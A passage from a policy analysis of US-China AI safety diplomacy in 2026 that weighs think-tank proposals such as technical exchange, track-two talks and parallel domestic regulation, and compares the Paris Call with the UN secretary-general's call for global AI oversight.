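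Discussions at Brookings, another Washington think tank, have emphasized modest technical exchange. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported on one in October about how to make the new dialogue practical. Specialists could compare ways of testing models without sharing the models or reopening the dispute over chips, which would avoid much of what went wrong in Geneva. But the most valuable tests are sensitive. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains knowledge that neither government would want to spread, and its results would show a rival how capable the model was.

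Unofficial talks can prepare some of this work. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes a network of meetings at universities and think tanks where American and Chinese experts discuss the dangers they share. Participants can try out a definition of an incident without committing their governments to it, but they cannot make their governments adopt it. The official dialogue would therefore need people who can understand what the experts worked out.

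Parallel domestic action, the approach associated with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, depends least on trust. Each government would regulate its own developers without waiting for a treaty. Rules that protect a country from its own models are worth having whatever its rival does, so they avoid the prisoner's dilemma. Such rules would also make an incident channel more useful, because governments can't pass on warnings that companies never give them. The approach is much weaker for measures that would slow a country's leading developers, since each government would be tempted to exempt them unless it could see the other restraining its own.

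The Center for American Progress wants early talks on the pace of AI development because it sees time as the scarcest resource. Of the proposals that involve talks, this is the most ambitious and the furthest from what either government has put on the agenda. It would have the two governments discuss the hardest issue when they have not yet agreed on what counts as an incident, and failure could discredit the easier steps.

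Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, emphasized working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms over any single agreement. He told the Associated Press in September that they suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". He was speaking about relations in general, but his point is relevant to AI because the Geneva talks created no lasting institution. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, suggested that the two governments might choose "something relatively easy to start" because early results could build trust. He was contrasting farm trade with AI and chips, which he considered more contentious. This suggests that even if the governments try to build trust through small steps, they may not start with AI.

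### The UN call and the Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was one of two efforts in November 2026 to involve more countries. Six governments, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on November 9, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

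Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked all countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The proposal goes further than the Paris Call and would include the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, but it is only a request. Governments would still have to decide whether the framework would be binding and who would oversee it.

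| | Paris Call | UN secretary-general's call |
|---|---|---|
| Who is involved | 6 governments and 10 companies | Addressed to every country |
| What it asks for | Outside testing and incident alerts | A global framework with independent oversight |
| Deadline | None | One year |
| Washington and Beijing | Neither signed | Neither bound by it |

One advantage of the Paris Call over the talks between governments is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, so these companies could warn other countries about their American models even though Washington has not promised to do so. How useful the warnings are depends on what the companies choose to report, since nobody can compel them under the Call. The Call also does nothing about the main worry between the United States and China, which is what each might be building in secret.

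The United States openly opposes the UN proposal. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, four days before Guterres spoke, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China has supported a leading role for the UN since the Geneva talks. It risks little by doing so as long as the United States is certain to refuse, so its support is weak evidence of what it would accept if the United States changed its position.
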